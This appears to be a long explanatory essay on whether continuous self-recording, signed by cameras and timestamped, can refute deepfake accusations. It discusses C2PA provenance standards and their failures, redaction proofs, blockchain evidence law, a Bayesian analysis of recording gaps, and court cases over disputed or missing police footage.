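A signature shows which camera recorded the footage, but not who was wearing it. A camera worn on the chest seldom films its wearer's face, so the councillor's husband could have been wearing the camera on Tuesday evening. A reflection in a mirror, a voice or the other people in the room may show who the wearer was. The signature helps only by showing that nobody inserted these details afterwards.

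People can also perform for a camera that signs its recordings, as police officers have sometimes done for body cameras. Sony acknowledges in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its service for photographers verifies how someone made a photo, but not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

A signing camera can film a deepfake playing on a display and will sign the result, as Boneh and colleagues pointed out in 2019. They expected this to be hard to detect from the picture alone. Sony now checks that its cameras photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, notes that Apple does not say in its technical paper whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Developers have also objected that Apple's system could sign such photographs, according to InfoQ's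 *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

A lifelog may have an advantage over a single photograph, because fooling a worn camera for a whole evening is presumably much harder than arranging one still picture. The view has to change correctly every time the wearer turns or walks across the room. But an accuser who disputes five minutes of footage will care mostly about those five minutes, and the advantage depends on the examiner seeing much more of the evening, which the wearer might not like to show.

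### Which cameras sign what they record

Few people would build such a system themselves. The closest to a common one is C2PA, an open provenance standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A device or program that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called Content Credentials, that describes how a file was made. Compatible editing software can add later changes to the record. Gregory, who has worked on trustworthy cameras for the human rights organisation WITNESS since the war in Syria, names Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies using the standard.

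Ordinary buyers can now get phones and cameras that sign photographs. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo from their built-in camera app. *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025) reported that some Leica cameras also had the feature in 2025, while Sony and Nikon offered theirs only to news agencies. Sony has since opened its service to individual photographers for $24.99 a year.

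Lifeloggers need video, but support for signing it has lagged behind support for signing still photos. Sony announced the PXW-Z300 in 2025 as the first video camera to record C2PA credentials, but intended it for news organisations. Sony's service for individual photographers still excluded video in December 2026. Google said at its developer conference in May 2026 that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would soon mark video as well, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026).

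Version 2.3 of the standard, released in December 2025, extends it to live streams by signing them in segments, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026*. This is close to the councillor's scheme, since a lifelog, like a live stream, has no finished file to sign while recording continues. But the signing devices now on sale are phones and cameras designed to be held or mounted, not worn all day.

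The audience must also be able to read the credentials. Since September 2026, Google Messages has displayed them for compatible photos, video and audio on Android phones. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, stresses that the app does not tell users whether something is real or fake, and that it shows nothing for a file without credentials. SoftwareSeni reports that platforms often strip the credentials when they process an upload. Processing also changes the bytes, so the file's hash no longer matches the original's. A councillor who posts the kitchen footage online must therefore keep the original file for anyone who wants to check it.

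The bribery video's lack of credentials would prove very little. Most genuine recordings still come from devices that don't sign them, and one that did have credentials could lose them when shared on a social network.

### When the keys fail

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in it eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera could sign an image it had not taken, and he later got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

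Revoking the certificates did not stop people from being fooled, because the available verification tools did not check by default whether a manufacturer had revoked a certificate. They continued to accept images they should have rejected. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change this, and he thought Nikon had done all it could.

Revocation also hurts honest users. If the maker of the councillor's camera had to revoke its certificates, the councillor might no longer be able to use the signatures to prove that a camera had made the segments recorded under them, even the genuine ones. The timestamps would still be valid, because they don't depend on the camera's key, so the councillor could still prove that the kitchen footage existed by midnight on Tuesday. This is a good reason to lodge hashes with an independent service even if the camera signs everything.

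Phone credentials are also vulnerable. The Pixel camera app holds the highest security rating that the C2PA programme currently defines. When Google (2025) announced the rating, it acknowledged that any claim about a photo is only as secure as the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security updates. In August 2026, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image with valid credentials that identified it as an unedited Pixel photo, and argued that Google could not realistically repair the weakness in existing phones.

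Apple designed Reference Image to avoid relying on the phone's software in this way. Apple argues that other systems sign a picture after software has processed it, so anyone who has taken control of that software can substitute a different picture before it is signed. In Apple's special mode, the image sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them. According to Gregory, each sensor generates its own key pair at the factory and never releases the private key. The owner can later send this signed "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check it, process it into a viewable picture and add Apple's signature. Gregory considers this the most reliable method of capture so far.

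Even so, Apple's system suits a photojournalist better than a lifelogger. It covers only photographs, and the owner has to switch the mode on. It doesn't rely on location data, which protects photographers in dangerous places but means the councillor has to prove the location from what is in the picture. Apple also designed it so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. A lifelogger wants the opposite, because the value of a continuous archive depends on showing that one device recorded all of it.

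Apple can also revoke every picture from a sensor if a series of them differs too much from what Apple's sensors should physically produce. An AI model makes this judgment, and Apple keeps the details secret so that forgers cannot study them. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means an archive could be discredited by a judgment that neither its owner nor a court's expert can fully examine.

### Showing the kitchen without showing the child

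The Merkle tree lets the councillor release five minutes and keep the rest of the day private, but those five minutes can be verified only if they are unedited. If the councillor blurs the child's face, the file changes, so its hash no longer matches and the camera's signature fails.

Hashing sound and picture separately is a simple solution to part of the problem. The tree then has 384 entries at the bottom, and checking one takes nine further hashes, or 288 bytes. The councillor could release a silent picture of the kitchen and still prove that it was unaltered, which would be useful where the law restricts recording other people's conversations. Leaving out the sound might look evasive, though, if the dispute is about what somebody said.

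Blurring is harder because it alters the picture itself. With Sony's commercial solution, a photographer uploads an image and receives a report on how they captured and edited it. The photographer can choose much of what the report discloses without revealing the original to the recipient, who has to trust Sony's analysis.

Liu and colleagues use protected areas of a server's processor, each of which runs one approved editing operation and signs a record of it. A viewer can then check which filters were applied, and in what order, without trusting the person who applied them. Their prototype took about 44 seconds to upload and process a ten-second clip with six filters. If the time increased in proportion to length, a five-minute segment would take about 22 minutes. That is tolerable for a lifelogger who releases a few segments in a dispute, but far too slow for processing the whole archive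 in advance. The prototype's phone app, which captured the video, also remained vulnerable to attacks on the operating system.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust an editor. It is a mathematical proof that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a picture exists whose hash is the one the camera signed, and that blurring one area of that picture produces exactly the picture on display. The examiner sees the hash, the blurred picture and the proof, but not the original.

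In *ZK-IMG*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) present software that does this for 720-line high-definition images. Several earlier systems had managed only 128 by 128 pixels, too small to show much detail. An examiner could check a proof in as little as 5.6 milliseconds, but the lowest cost they report for producing one is $0.48 per image. Five minutes of video at thirty frames a second contains 9,000 frames, so proving each separately would cost about $4,300. A few still frames would be affordable, and newer methods may well be cheaper.

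These proofs can be no more reliable than the camera. Kang and colleagues assume a tamper-proof device that signs only what it photographs, an assumption that failed at Nikon. An examiner also has to consider what the blur might hide. A blurred child at a kitchen table is unlikely to concern the examiner, but a blurred clock or calendar would.

### How China and Vermont treat such records

Courts can consider hashes and signatures under ordinary rules of evidence, but some lawmakers have written special rules for blockchain records. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court first upheld blockchain evidence in June 2018, according to *Evidentiary value and evidentiary status of blockchain evidence*. The Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021) set out a national approach, in force since 1 August 2021.

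Article 16 allows a court to presume that nobody has tampered with data since its upload to a blockchain, if the data passes a technical consistency check. The other side can rebut the presumption with sufficient evidence. Under Article 17, if a party gives reasonable grounds for doubt, the court must consider whether the storage platform meets official standards and whether a party with an interest in the platform improperly interfered with the collection or storage of the evidence. A lifelogger who ran the platform would be in a weak position if the other side raised the question of interference.

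Article 18 deals with what happened before the upload, which the presumption doesn't cover. If the accuser offers evidence or grounds for claiming that the kitchen footage was already false when the councillor uploaded it, the court must look into the claim. It may require the councillor to prove that the footage was authentic, and it can consider the source, how the data was created, the testimony of third parties and related data. If the councillor offers no evidence or reasonable grounds and nothing else supports the footage, the court cannot accept it as authentic. The camera's signature would be most useful here, because it covers the period between filming and upload, which the blockchain cannot.

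Vermont's statute, *Blockchain enabling* (Vermont General Assembly, last amended in 2024), makes a similar distinction. A blockchain record needs no further witness to authenticate it if a qualified person swears to when it entered the blockchain, when it was retrieved, and that it was kept there as a regular practice. The court then presumes that the record is authentic, that it joined the blockchain on the recorded date, and that the person whom the blockchain identifies as having recorded it did so. The court does not presume that the contents are true.

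An opponent can rebut the presumption with enough evidence to support a finding that the record is not authentic, and does not have to persuade the jury that its contents are inaccurate. In Vermont, the councillor could therefore show fairly easily that the footage, or its hash, was on the blockchain by Tuesday midnight, but would still have to persuade the jury that the footage showed the councillor at home.

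The statute also treats a blockchain record with the required declaration as a business record, which is an exception to the hearsay rule, unless the record's source or preparation suggests that it is untrustworthy. A lifelogging company could probably use this provision for its own storage logs. The provision is much less likely to cover the councillor's recorded denials, because a person talking in a kitchen is not keeping business records.

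## When does a continuous record refute a fake?

The councillor's kitchen footage is useful because the bribery video has a date. If the accuser places the meeting at seven o'clock on Tuesday in a hotel across town, five minutes of genuine kitchen footage from that time would contradict the story. If the accuser says only "Tuesday evening", the councillor needs footage of the whole evening.

How much a gap in the record matters depends on how far the councillor was from the hotel. Suppose the camera was off for twenty minutes while it charged. If the hotel is half an hour's drive away, the councillor could not have gone there and back, and the footage on either side of the gap is almost as good as an unbroken record. If the hotel is round the corner, the councillor could have walked there, taken the bribe and returned before the recording resumed.

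An alibi doesn't help against a fake set in a place where the person really was. A forger could insert a request for money into a planning meeting that a councillor did attend, and footage of them there would only support the story. To refute it, the councillor would need a recording of what people said, which a silent camera that takes occasional stills would not provide.

Accusers can also change their story. Someone who learns that the councillor was at home on Tuesday can say the meeting must have been on Wednesday. The councillor would therefore want the accuser to commit to a time before finding out what the archive covers. In American federal courts, Rule 12.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires prosecutors who want advance notice of an alibi to first state the time, date and place of the alleged offence, but someone who posts a video online has no such duty.

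A fake with no date is much harder to refute. *Deep Fakes* gives the hypothetical example of a video showing an American soldier murdering a civilian in an Afghan village. A soldier who had spent nine months in the area would have to show that the murder didn't happen on any of about 270 days. At sixteen hours a day, that is 4,320 hours of footage, which would take a person about two years to watch at forty hours a week. Software could search it much faster, and the weather or the soldier's haircut in the fake might narrow the dates. But no search can cover the hours when the camera was off, and the other side could reasonably ask to run its own search of the entire archive.

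### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much an alibi helps the councillor and how much a gap can hurt. Suppose the accuser says the bribe happened at a specific time. The councillor's log for that time must contain footage of the councillor elsewhere, a gap, or footage of the bribe.

| What the log has for that time | Probability if the bribe happened | Probability if the video is fake |
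|---|---|---|
| The councillor elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| A gap | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The bribe | 0.38 | 0 |

The 0.02 is the chance that a guilty councillor forged the kitchen footage or gave the camera to somebody else to wear. The 0.60 is high because people who plan to take a bribe will often switch off their cameras first. An innocent councillor's camera is off a tenth of the time anyway.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one account than under its rival. Footage of the councillor elsewhere has a probability of 0.90 if the video is fake and 0.02 if the bribe happened, so the likelihood ratio is 45 to 1 in favour of innocence. A gap in the recording has a probability of 0.60 if the bribe happened and 0.10 if the video is fake, so the ratio is 6 to 1 in favour of guilt.

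The effect on a viewer's opinion depends on what they thought before. A viewer who found the bribery video convincing might put the chance that it is genuine at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The kitchen footage cuts those odds to 4 to 45, or about 8 percent. A gap in the record instead raises them to 24 to 1, or 96 percent. One in ten innocent people who record themselves will have a gap at the wrong moment and be worse off than if they had recorded nothing, at least while having no log doesn't itself attract suspicion.

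The 45 depends heavily on the 0.02. If forging footage or lending out the camera became easy enough to raise that figure to 0.30, and the other two figures in the column fell in proportion, they would be about 0.43 and 0.27. The kitchen footage would then favour innocence by only 3 to 1, and the same viewer would still put the chance that the bribery video was genuine at 57 percent. The penalty for a gap would shrink much less, from 6 to about 4.3. The main benefit of signed segments and outside timestamps is that they keep the 0.02 low.

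A gap also counts more heavily against the councillor if they could have deleted footage without leaving a trace, because a guilty councillor would then delete the bribe and report a gap. The probability of a gap if the councillor is guilty would be 0.60 plus 0.38, or 0.98, and the ratio would rise to almost 10 to 1.

Some gaps in the record don't count against the wearer. If the councillor takes the camera off at eleven every night and the accuser says the bribe took place at midnight, a gap was nearly certain whether or not the bribe happened, so it favours neither side. A gap also counts little against someone accused of something unplanned, such as a drunken insult, because they would have had no reason to switch off the camera beforehand.

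On the same figures, a fake without a date is hard to refute. Suppose the councillor searches the whole archive and finds nothing that resembles the video. This is certain to happen if the video is fake, but it would also happen 62 percent of the time if the bribe was real, because the bribe fell in a gap in the record or the councillor falsified it. An empty search therefore favours innocence by only 1.6 to 1, and the viewer who was 80 percent sure the video was real would still be 71 percent sure.

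### Forgers who know when the camera is off

So far we have assumed that the forger picks a time without knowing when the record has gaps, but many forgers would have some idea. A colleague can see whether the councillor is wearing a recording pendant, and a former partner knows that the councillor takes it off in the bedroom. An employee of the company that stores the archive might be able to list every gap.

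Suppose half of forgers know the recorder's habits well enough to always choose a gap, and the other half still choose blindly. The chance that a fake lands in a gap rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the chance that the log shows an innocent councillor elsewhere falls from 0.90 to 0.45. But a gap is no longer much evidence of guilt, because it is only about 1.1 times as likely if the councillor is guilty (0.60) as if the councillor is innocent (0.55). If every forger could find the gaps, a gap would slightly favour innocence.

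This helps the innocent councillor only if the audience takes such forgers into account. A viewer who assumes that a forger would have chosen blindly will still apply the 6 to 1 penalty and be 96 percent sure of the councillor's guilt, when the correct figure is 81 percent.

A councillor who switches the camera off at the same times every day has an innocent explanation for each gap, but an observant forger can work out the timetable. Irregular gaps are harder to exploit but look more suspicious. The councillor could keep the camera secret, but then it could not deter anyone, and secret recording is illegal in some places.

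### Texas, Pikesville and Dodger Stadium

In *United States v. Hernandez*, according to the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, an informant gave the US government fake recordings that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case, and the docket contains no explanation. The details came out only in January 2026, when a federal court in Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the recordings, and that nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught them.

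A lifelog might have helped the accused. A federal indictment normally alleges that a crime took place "on or about" a particular date, so the accused would at least have known which days to search. Footage from those days could have contradicted an invented meeting, but if the informant really met the accused and falsified what was said, only a sound recording would have helped. Either way, the lifelog would probably have come too late to prevent the indictment, since a grand jury meets in private and usually hears only the prosecution's evidence.

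Eric Eiswert would have had more trouble using a continuous record to refute a fake. He was principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland when, on 17 January 2024, a clip began to spread in which he seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks behind closed doors. An Instagram page with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. GZERO Media reported that he had to leave the school temporarily, and he told Segelbaum and Griffin (2025), in *‘Life will never be the same’*, that the recording had changed his life forever.

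Police took more than three months to arrest the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They alleged that he had used the school's internet connection to look for AI tools and had sent emails about the recording. The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reports that he wanted revenge because Eiswert had started investigating improper payments that Darien made to a coach who was his roommate.

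Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail. In 2026 he pleaded guilty in a separate federal case to sexually exploiting a child, according to The Banner. Eiswert sued Darien and the school system, which he said had refused to correct the record, and the parties settled. Eiswert is now a middle school principal.

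A remark made behind closed doors could date from any of several hundred working days, so Eiswert would have had to search them all. In the worked example, finding nothing favoured a fake by only 1.6 to 1. He would also have needed sound, but Maryland generally requires everyone's consent to record a private conversation, and a principal could hardly get that from every teacher, parent and pupil. Darien was also a colleague, and so well placed to notice when a camera was off.

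Investigators solved the case by tracing the forger, and they did not need to know where Eiswert had been on any particular day. The result is encouraging, but a more careful forger would have avoided the school's network, and Eiswert had to wait three months to be cleared.

Juan Catalan's case involved no synthetic media, but it shows how precise an alibi may have to be. On 12 May 2003 a gunman killed 16-year-old Martha Puebla outside her home in Los Angeles. Police arrested Catalan in August. Innocence Project's *How a Taping of 'Curb Your Enthusiasm' Saved an Innocent Man* (2017) recounts that he could not remember where he had been until his girlfriend reminded him that he had taken his daughter to a baseball game at Dodger Stadium. They still had the tickets, but the television and stadium footage was too poor to identify him. His lawyer, Todd Melnik, found him in unused footage from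 the HBO comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, which had been filming in the same part of the stadium that night.

Many versions of the story credit this footage with freeing him. But Melnik later acknowledged that HBO had shot it about an hour and a half before the killing, according to VICE's *Did Footage From ‘Curb Your Enthusiasm’ Really Help Clear a Man*. The stadium was roughly 20 miles from the scene, and prosecutors argued that Catalan had time to get there.

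The phone evidence was better, though accounts of it differ. The Innocence Project says that phone records placed Catalan at the stadium at the time of the murder. But *How baseball, 'Curb' saved a man's life* (2017) reports that his phone connected to a tower near the stadium at 10:12 p.m., 31 minutes before the murder. He could have covered 20 miles in that time by averaging about 39 miles an hour, which is quite possible on a freeway at night.

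Melnik's account makes the alibi look even narrower. He told the fact-checking site Snopes in 2025 that Catalan had dropped his cousin off round the corner from the scene within a minute or two of the killing. Melnik considered the phone records the most important evidence, and VICE reports that some calls indicated Catalan was already home when Puebla died. Deseret News reported in 2004 that a judge had ruled there was no evidence to try Catalan. He had spent about five months in jail, and Los Angeles later paid him $320,000 to settle a lawsuit.

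A lifelog would have covered the minutes that mattered. Footage of the drive home, the cousin getting out and Catalan's front door could have settled the question in a day. But it would also have shown prosecutors that Catalan was round the corner from a murder at almost the moment it happened, so he would have needed the footage to continue without a break.

The HBO footage had one advantage over a lifelog, because the film crew had never met Catalan and had no reason to help him. In terms of the worked example, the chance that the footage was forged was close to zero. A lifelog would have covered the relevant hour, which the footage missed, but Catalan would have had to persuade people that he had not tampered with it.

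### Which alibis people believe

Catalan's difficulty in remembering is common. Police often ask suspects about an unremarkable day weeks or months earlier. Ronald Cotton, an American who spent more than ten years in prison for rapes he did not commit, confused two weekends and gave police an alibi that did not check out. People who judge alibis may not appreciate how hard it is to remember such details. Olson and Wells (2012), in *Alibi-Generation Effect*, tested whether a suspect's alibi is more convincing to people who have had to produce one themselves, and reported that the experience influences their judgement.

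A lifelog helps with this even if nobody else ever sees it. Catalan could have used one to find out within minutes that he was at the baseball game, and Melnik could have started looking for footage and phone records straight away. The person who keeps the lifelog doesn't have to convince anyone that it is genuine, because they use it only to find evidence that other people hold. Early lifeloggers wanted their archives for a similar purpose.

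An alibi usually needs support, which psychologists divide into physical evidence, such as a receipt or a video, and witness testimony. People tend to give physical evidence more weight, especially if it is hard to fabricate. They also believe strangers more readily than the suspect's friends and relatives, who have a motive to lie. Few suspects have strong physical evidence, and video has traditionally been some of the strongest.

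A lifelog is hard to place on this scale. It is a video, but video is no longer hard to fabricate, and the person who recorded it has the most obvious motive to lie. A juror could treat it like footage from a shop's security camera or like the suspect's own word. If jurors treat it like the suspect's word, the councillor's expensive archive may be little more persuasive than the councillor's husband saying they were both at home.

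The husband might also change his mind. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes an experiment in which 109 participants each worked beside a partner who was secretly part of the research team, with a wall blocking their view of each other. The experimenter's phone then went missing from the next room. All the participants confirmed that their partner had not left. Several days later, the researchers told some of them that someone had identified the partner from a photograph, or that the partner appeared on camera footage, and asked them to confirm their account again. The paper's main finding is that such evidence makes alibi witnesses less available to an innocent suspect.

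A convincing deepfake could make honest witnesses doubt their own memories, as the incriminating evidence did in the experiment, and this is a good argument for self-recording. A recording from that evening would not change when the husband heard about the fake, and it might reassure him that he was right the first time. But the participants had to rely partly on inference because of the wall, and a husband who ate dinner across the table from the councillor would presumably be less likely to doubt his memory.

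Strong proof can also make a person look worse. Allison and Hawes gave 276 online participants a mock criminal case and varied whether the defendant's alibi was scandalous or neutral, whether he had a receipt, and whether he disclosed the alibi after one day or three weeks. Participants considered the defendant more trustworthy when he had no receipt. Perhaps a person who can document an ordinary evening seems too well prepared, in which case someone who can document every evening might seem more so. However, participants rated eight character traits as well as the alibi and the verdict, and with so many comparisons, this result could easily be a fluke.

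The result for scandal is easier to believe. Participants found the scandalous alibi less credible than the neutral one and thought less of the defendant on all eight traits. If the councillor's log for Tuesday evening had shown an affair instead of dinner and homework, it would logically be just as good an alibi, but people would be less likely to believe it. The timing of disclosure had little effect, although participants were more certain of their verdicts when the defendant gave his alibi early.

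### When the alibi is the fake

Anyone who can fabricate a video of a bribe can also fabricate a video of a quiet evening at home. The quiet evening is probably easier to fake, because the forger can imitate a real kitchen, a real family and perhaps thousands of hours of genuine footage. Litigants have already added people to genuine pictures. In *Mendones*, the California housing case, the judge found that someone had stitched a man into a photograph from a Ring doorbell camera. The man was in colour and the background was in black and white, a mismatch that a more careful forger would have avoided.

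Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, describes a more elaborate version in *Policing deepfakes*. A murder defendant claims to have been at a party several hundred miles from the killing. He has pictures from several devices, statements from people who appear in them, social media posts, a fuel receipt, images from the petrol station's camera and police records of his car's number plate. All of it is false, but a genuine police system supports the forged pictures because the defendant had someone drive a similar car with the same number plate past the police cameras.

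Such a defence exploits the way people add up evidence. If each of the six items favoured innocence by 3 to 1 and they were independent, together they would favour it by 729 to 1. But they are not independent, because one person arranged them all. Once the jury suspects that, the six together may count for little more than a single item. The same applies to a lifelog that combines video, sound, location and heart rate from devices one person controls.

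Sampson notes that the police must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas someone offering an alibi only has to show that it is likely to be true. English law is more generous to the defendant, because the prosecution must disprove the alibi. Even a fake that jurors half believe could therefore be enough for an acquittal. Sampson calls the scenario speculative, but it gives prosecutors a good reason to attack any alibi that rests on the defendant's own recording.

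American courts may get a list of grounds for such attacks. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Daniel Capra proposed that the explanatory note for draft Rule 901(c) list facts that could support a claim of AI fabrication. One is independent evidence that contradicts the item. The councillor's log contradicts the bribery video, but an accuser could fairly argue that the log isn't independent because the councillor made and kept it. The proposed list also includes gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper, and known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item, though many honest people now use such tools every day.

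People who record themselves honestly may also be tempted to forge footage. An innocent councillor who finds twenty minutes missing from Tuesday evening faces the penalty for a gap, and could use AI to fill it with a plausible scene of washing up. If anyone discovered the addition, people would have good reason to distrust the rest of the archive, including the genuine parts. English judges have long recognised this kind of behaviour, and tell juries that a false alibi does not by itself prove guilt, because people sometimes invent one to support a genuine defence.

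## What have courts learned from body cameras and dashcams?

Police officers have recorded their own conduct as evidence on a far larger scale than any group of lifeloggers. Law professor Mary Fan's *Missing Police Body Camera Videos* (2017) reports that hundreds of American departments had adopted body cameras to rebuild public trust after a series of shootings. In another article, *Justice Visualized*, she observes that courts have relied for centuries mainly on testimony about events they could not see. Body cameras let courts watch some of those events. They also help officers answer false complaints, and the councillor wants much the same from a lifelog.

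A police officer has institutional support that the councillor lacks. The department issues the camera, writes the rules on when to record, and normally stores the footage in a system the officer does not run. If someone disputes a recording, the department can send the system's administrator to explain how it works. A councillor who runs their own archive has no such witness. Police departments aren't neutral, though, since they have reasons to protect their officers.

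### Three claims that police footage was fake

Daniel Demissie sued the Las Vegas police and the owners of the Flamingo casino after a clash with casino security and his arrest in June 2023. He alleged that the police body-camera footage and the casino's surveillance video both contained "deepfake insertions" of words he had never spoken. He said a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video could not occur naturally and cast doubt on the whole recording.

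According to the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, two people vouched for the footage. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department never adds audio or video to an original recording and has no means of doing so. A forensic analyst for the casino's owner, Caesars, reported that its files were authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty". Demissie offered no rebuttal. The judge then watched the surveillance footage, found no evidence of alteration, and ruled in 2026 that Demissie's personal belief was not enough.

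Demissie had accused the defendants of spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence, so he had to show that spoliation had more likely than not occurred. Someone who only challenges a video's authenticity under Rule 901 does not carry that burden. Even so, Capra noted how much effort it took to dismiss Demissie's claim. A city and a casino company can easily afford a systems administrator's time and a forensic report, but a private person who keeps a lifelog might have to pay for both out of pocket.

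Demissie had also tried to postpone his deposition, arguing that the police might manipulate the recording. In an October order in *Demissie v. Ford* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada refused, because a licensed court reporter with an independent duty of accuracy would make the record and Demissie had given no reason to think the reporter would tamper with it. The councillor's archive most obviously lacks an outsider with professional obligations like these.

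The Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025) arose from a traffic stop. Medow, who was not the motorist, faced charges of impersonating a police officer, obstructing an officer and assaulting an officer causing bodily harm. The officer's body camera and in-car camera both recorded the encounter. According to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), Medow suggested that someone had altered the footage, or that it was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

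Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026) report in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* that Justice Brock Jones accepted without formal proof that realistic deepfakes are widespread, and warned courts not to let the hearing on whether digital evidence is authentic become meaningless. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage to incriminate Medow. Conspirators would have had to make two recordings from different positions agree, which is harder than altering one, though the police owned both cameras.

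The lawyer Emily Hazlett observes in Mach (2026), *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, that most Canadian deepfake disputes so far have resembled Medow's, with a criminal defendant attacking credible evidence as fake. She warns against taking comfort from the small number of cases, because successful deepfakes go undetected.

Newton Bryan made the broadest allegations. He said that Philadelphia police pinned him to a truck, threw him to the ground and tased him during a 2022 arrest, and that the arresting officer then manipulated the body-camera footage with AI. He also alleged that someone had altered the footage from every other officer at the scene, that dashcam video had gone missing, and that the version played in court left out some scenes. He said the authorities had refused his lawyer's requests for the originals.

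The federal trial court dismissed Bryan's complaint at an initial screening, so no one had to show that the footage was genuine. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 17 July in *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026). Bryan could not pursue his claims of malicious prosecution and an unfair trial while his conviction stood, and he had brought his claims of false arrest and excessive force too late. Neither ground depends on whether the footage was genuine, so the case is not evidence for or against the reliability of body cameras.

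*Demissie* is the most useful of the three for a lifelogger. The police won because they could explain how they stored the original file, and the explanation came from someone other than the officer who wore the camera. But none of the challengers had evidence of a competent forgery, so these cases don't show how well police records would withstand one. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reproduces a post in which a Washington Post reporter shows how easily OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 makes fake body-camera footage.

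Recordings from unconnected people are much harder to dismiss. Prosecutors of the 6 January 2021 US Capitol rioters aligned security cameras, police body cameras, journalists' footage, bystanders' videos and social media posts on a single timeline. ILTA, an association for legal technology, argues that a deepfake claim soon loses credibility when dozens of independent videos show the same person in the same place. A councillor eating dinner at home is unlikely to have even one independent video.

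### When the footage is missing

Officers wearing cameras have often failed to record the kind of event that led departments to buy them. Fan describes four fatal shootings. In Minneapolis, the officers at the scene of Justine Damond's death recorded none of it. In Baton Rouge, both officers involved in Alton Sterling's death reported that their cameras had fallen off. In Charlotte, an officer at the scene of Keith Scott's death did not fully activate his camera until after the shooting. In Chicago, the officer who shot Paul O'Neal in the back began recording only afterwards. All four departments required officers to record in such situations unless doing so was unsafe.

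The rules requiring officers to record were often weak. Fan collected the body-camera policies of major-city departments and found that more than half specified no consequences for failing to record. Several policies protected officers from discipline. Dashcams, which are older, had a similar problem. Chicago police officials found that 80 percent of dashcam recordings had no sound because of officers' errors or "intentional destruction".

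The worked example assumed that an innocent councillor's camera was off a tenth of the time, which may be too low for a device that someone has to switch on. An officer who is running or fighting may forget to do so, so innocent gaps are likely to cluster around the events that people later dispute. This makes each gap weaker evidence of guilt, but also makes the archive less likely to contain an alibi when its owner needs one. A lifelogging camera that runs all day would avoid forgotten switches, but its battery could still run out or it could fall off in a struggle.

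In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers recordings and other electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. It applies if the information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and it cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court may presume that a lost recording was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it, only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Even gross negligence does not justify these harsher measures.

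The Las Vegas police, who successfully defended their records against Demissie, had earlier lost a recording, with serious consequences for the department. In *Crema v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department* (2023), Eric Crema alleged that officers had held him down on hot asphalt outside a Lowe's store in June 2015. Only one officer wore a camera, and she uploaded the footage the same day. Department policy was to keep footage of a misdemeanour arrest for a year, but the system automatically deleted unlabelled recordings after 45 days. Two supervisors watched the recording and wrote reports on the incident, but nobody labelled it for longer storage, and the system deleted it after 52 days.

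The department argued that this was routine maintenance and that witnesses could describe what had happened. The judge replied that the officers' own accounts were no substitute for the video. He barred the defendants from disputing Crema's account of how much force the officers used, what he did on the ground and how long they kept him there. He also inferred that they had intended to deprive Crema of the footage, partly because the system's access log showed that the officer with the camera had reopened the file ten days after the arrest.

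The log could identify who had opened the recording but could not restore the footage. The administrator's declaration in *Demissie* responded to an accusation that someone had added speech, while the issue in *Crema* was whether anyone had kept the footage. The hashes in the councillor's scheme would likewise expose an alteration but would not preserve the footage. The remedy was also slow, since the judge ruled more than eight years after the arrest.

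Other courts have responded less severely to lost video. *Browder v. Albuquerque* (2016), a case summary by the law firm K&L Gates, describes a dispute over a crash involving a police officer. The defendants lost video that several of their representatives had already watched. The judge allowed the plaintiff to show that the video had existed and that the defendants had lost it through negligence, and ordered the city to pay the costs of raising the matter. If a deputy testified about what he had seen on the video, the judge would tell jurors to draw whatever inference they thought appropriate.

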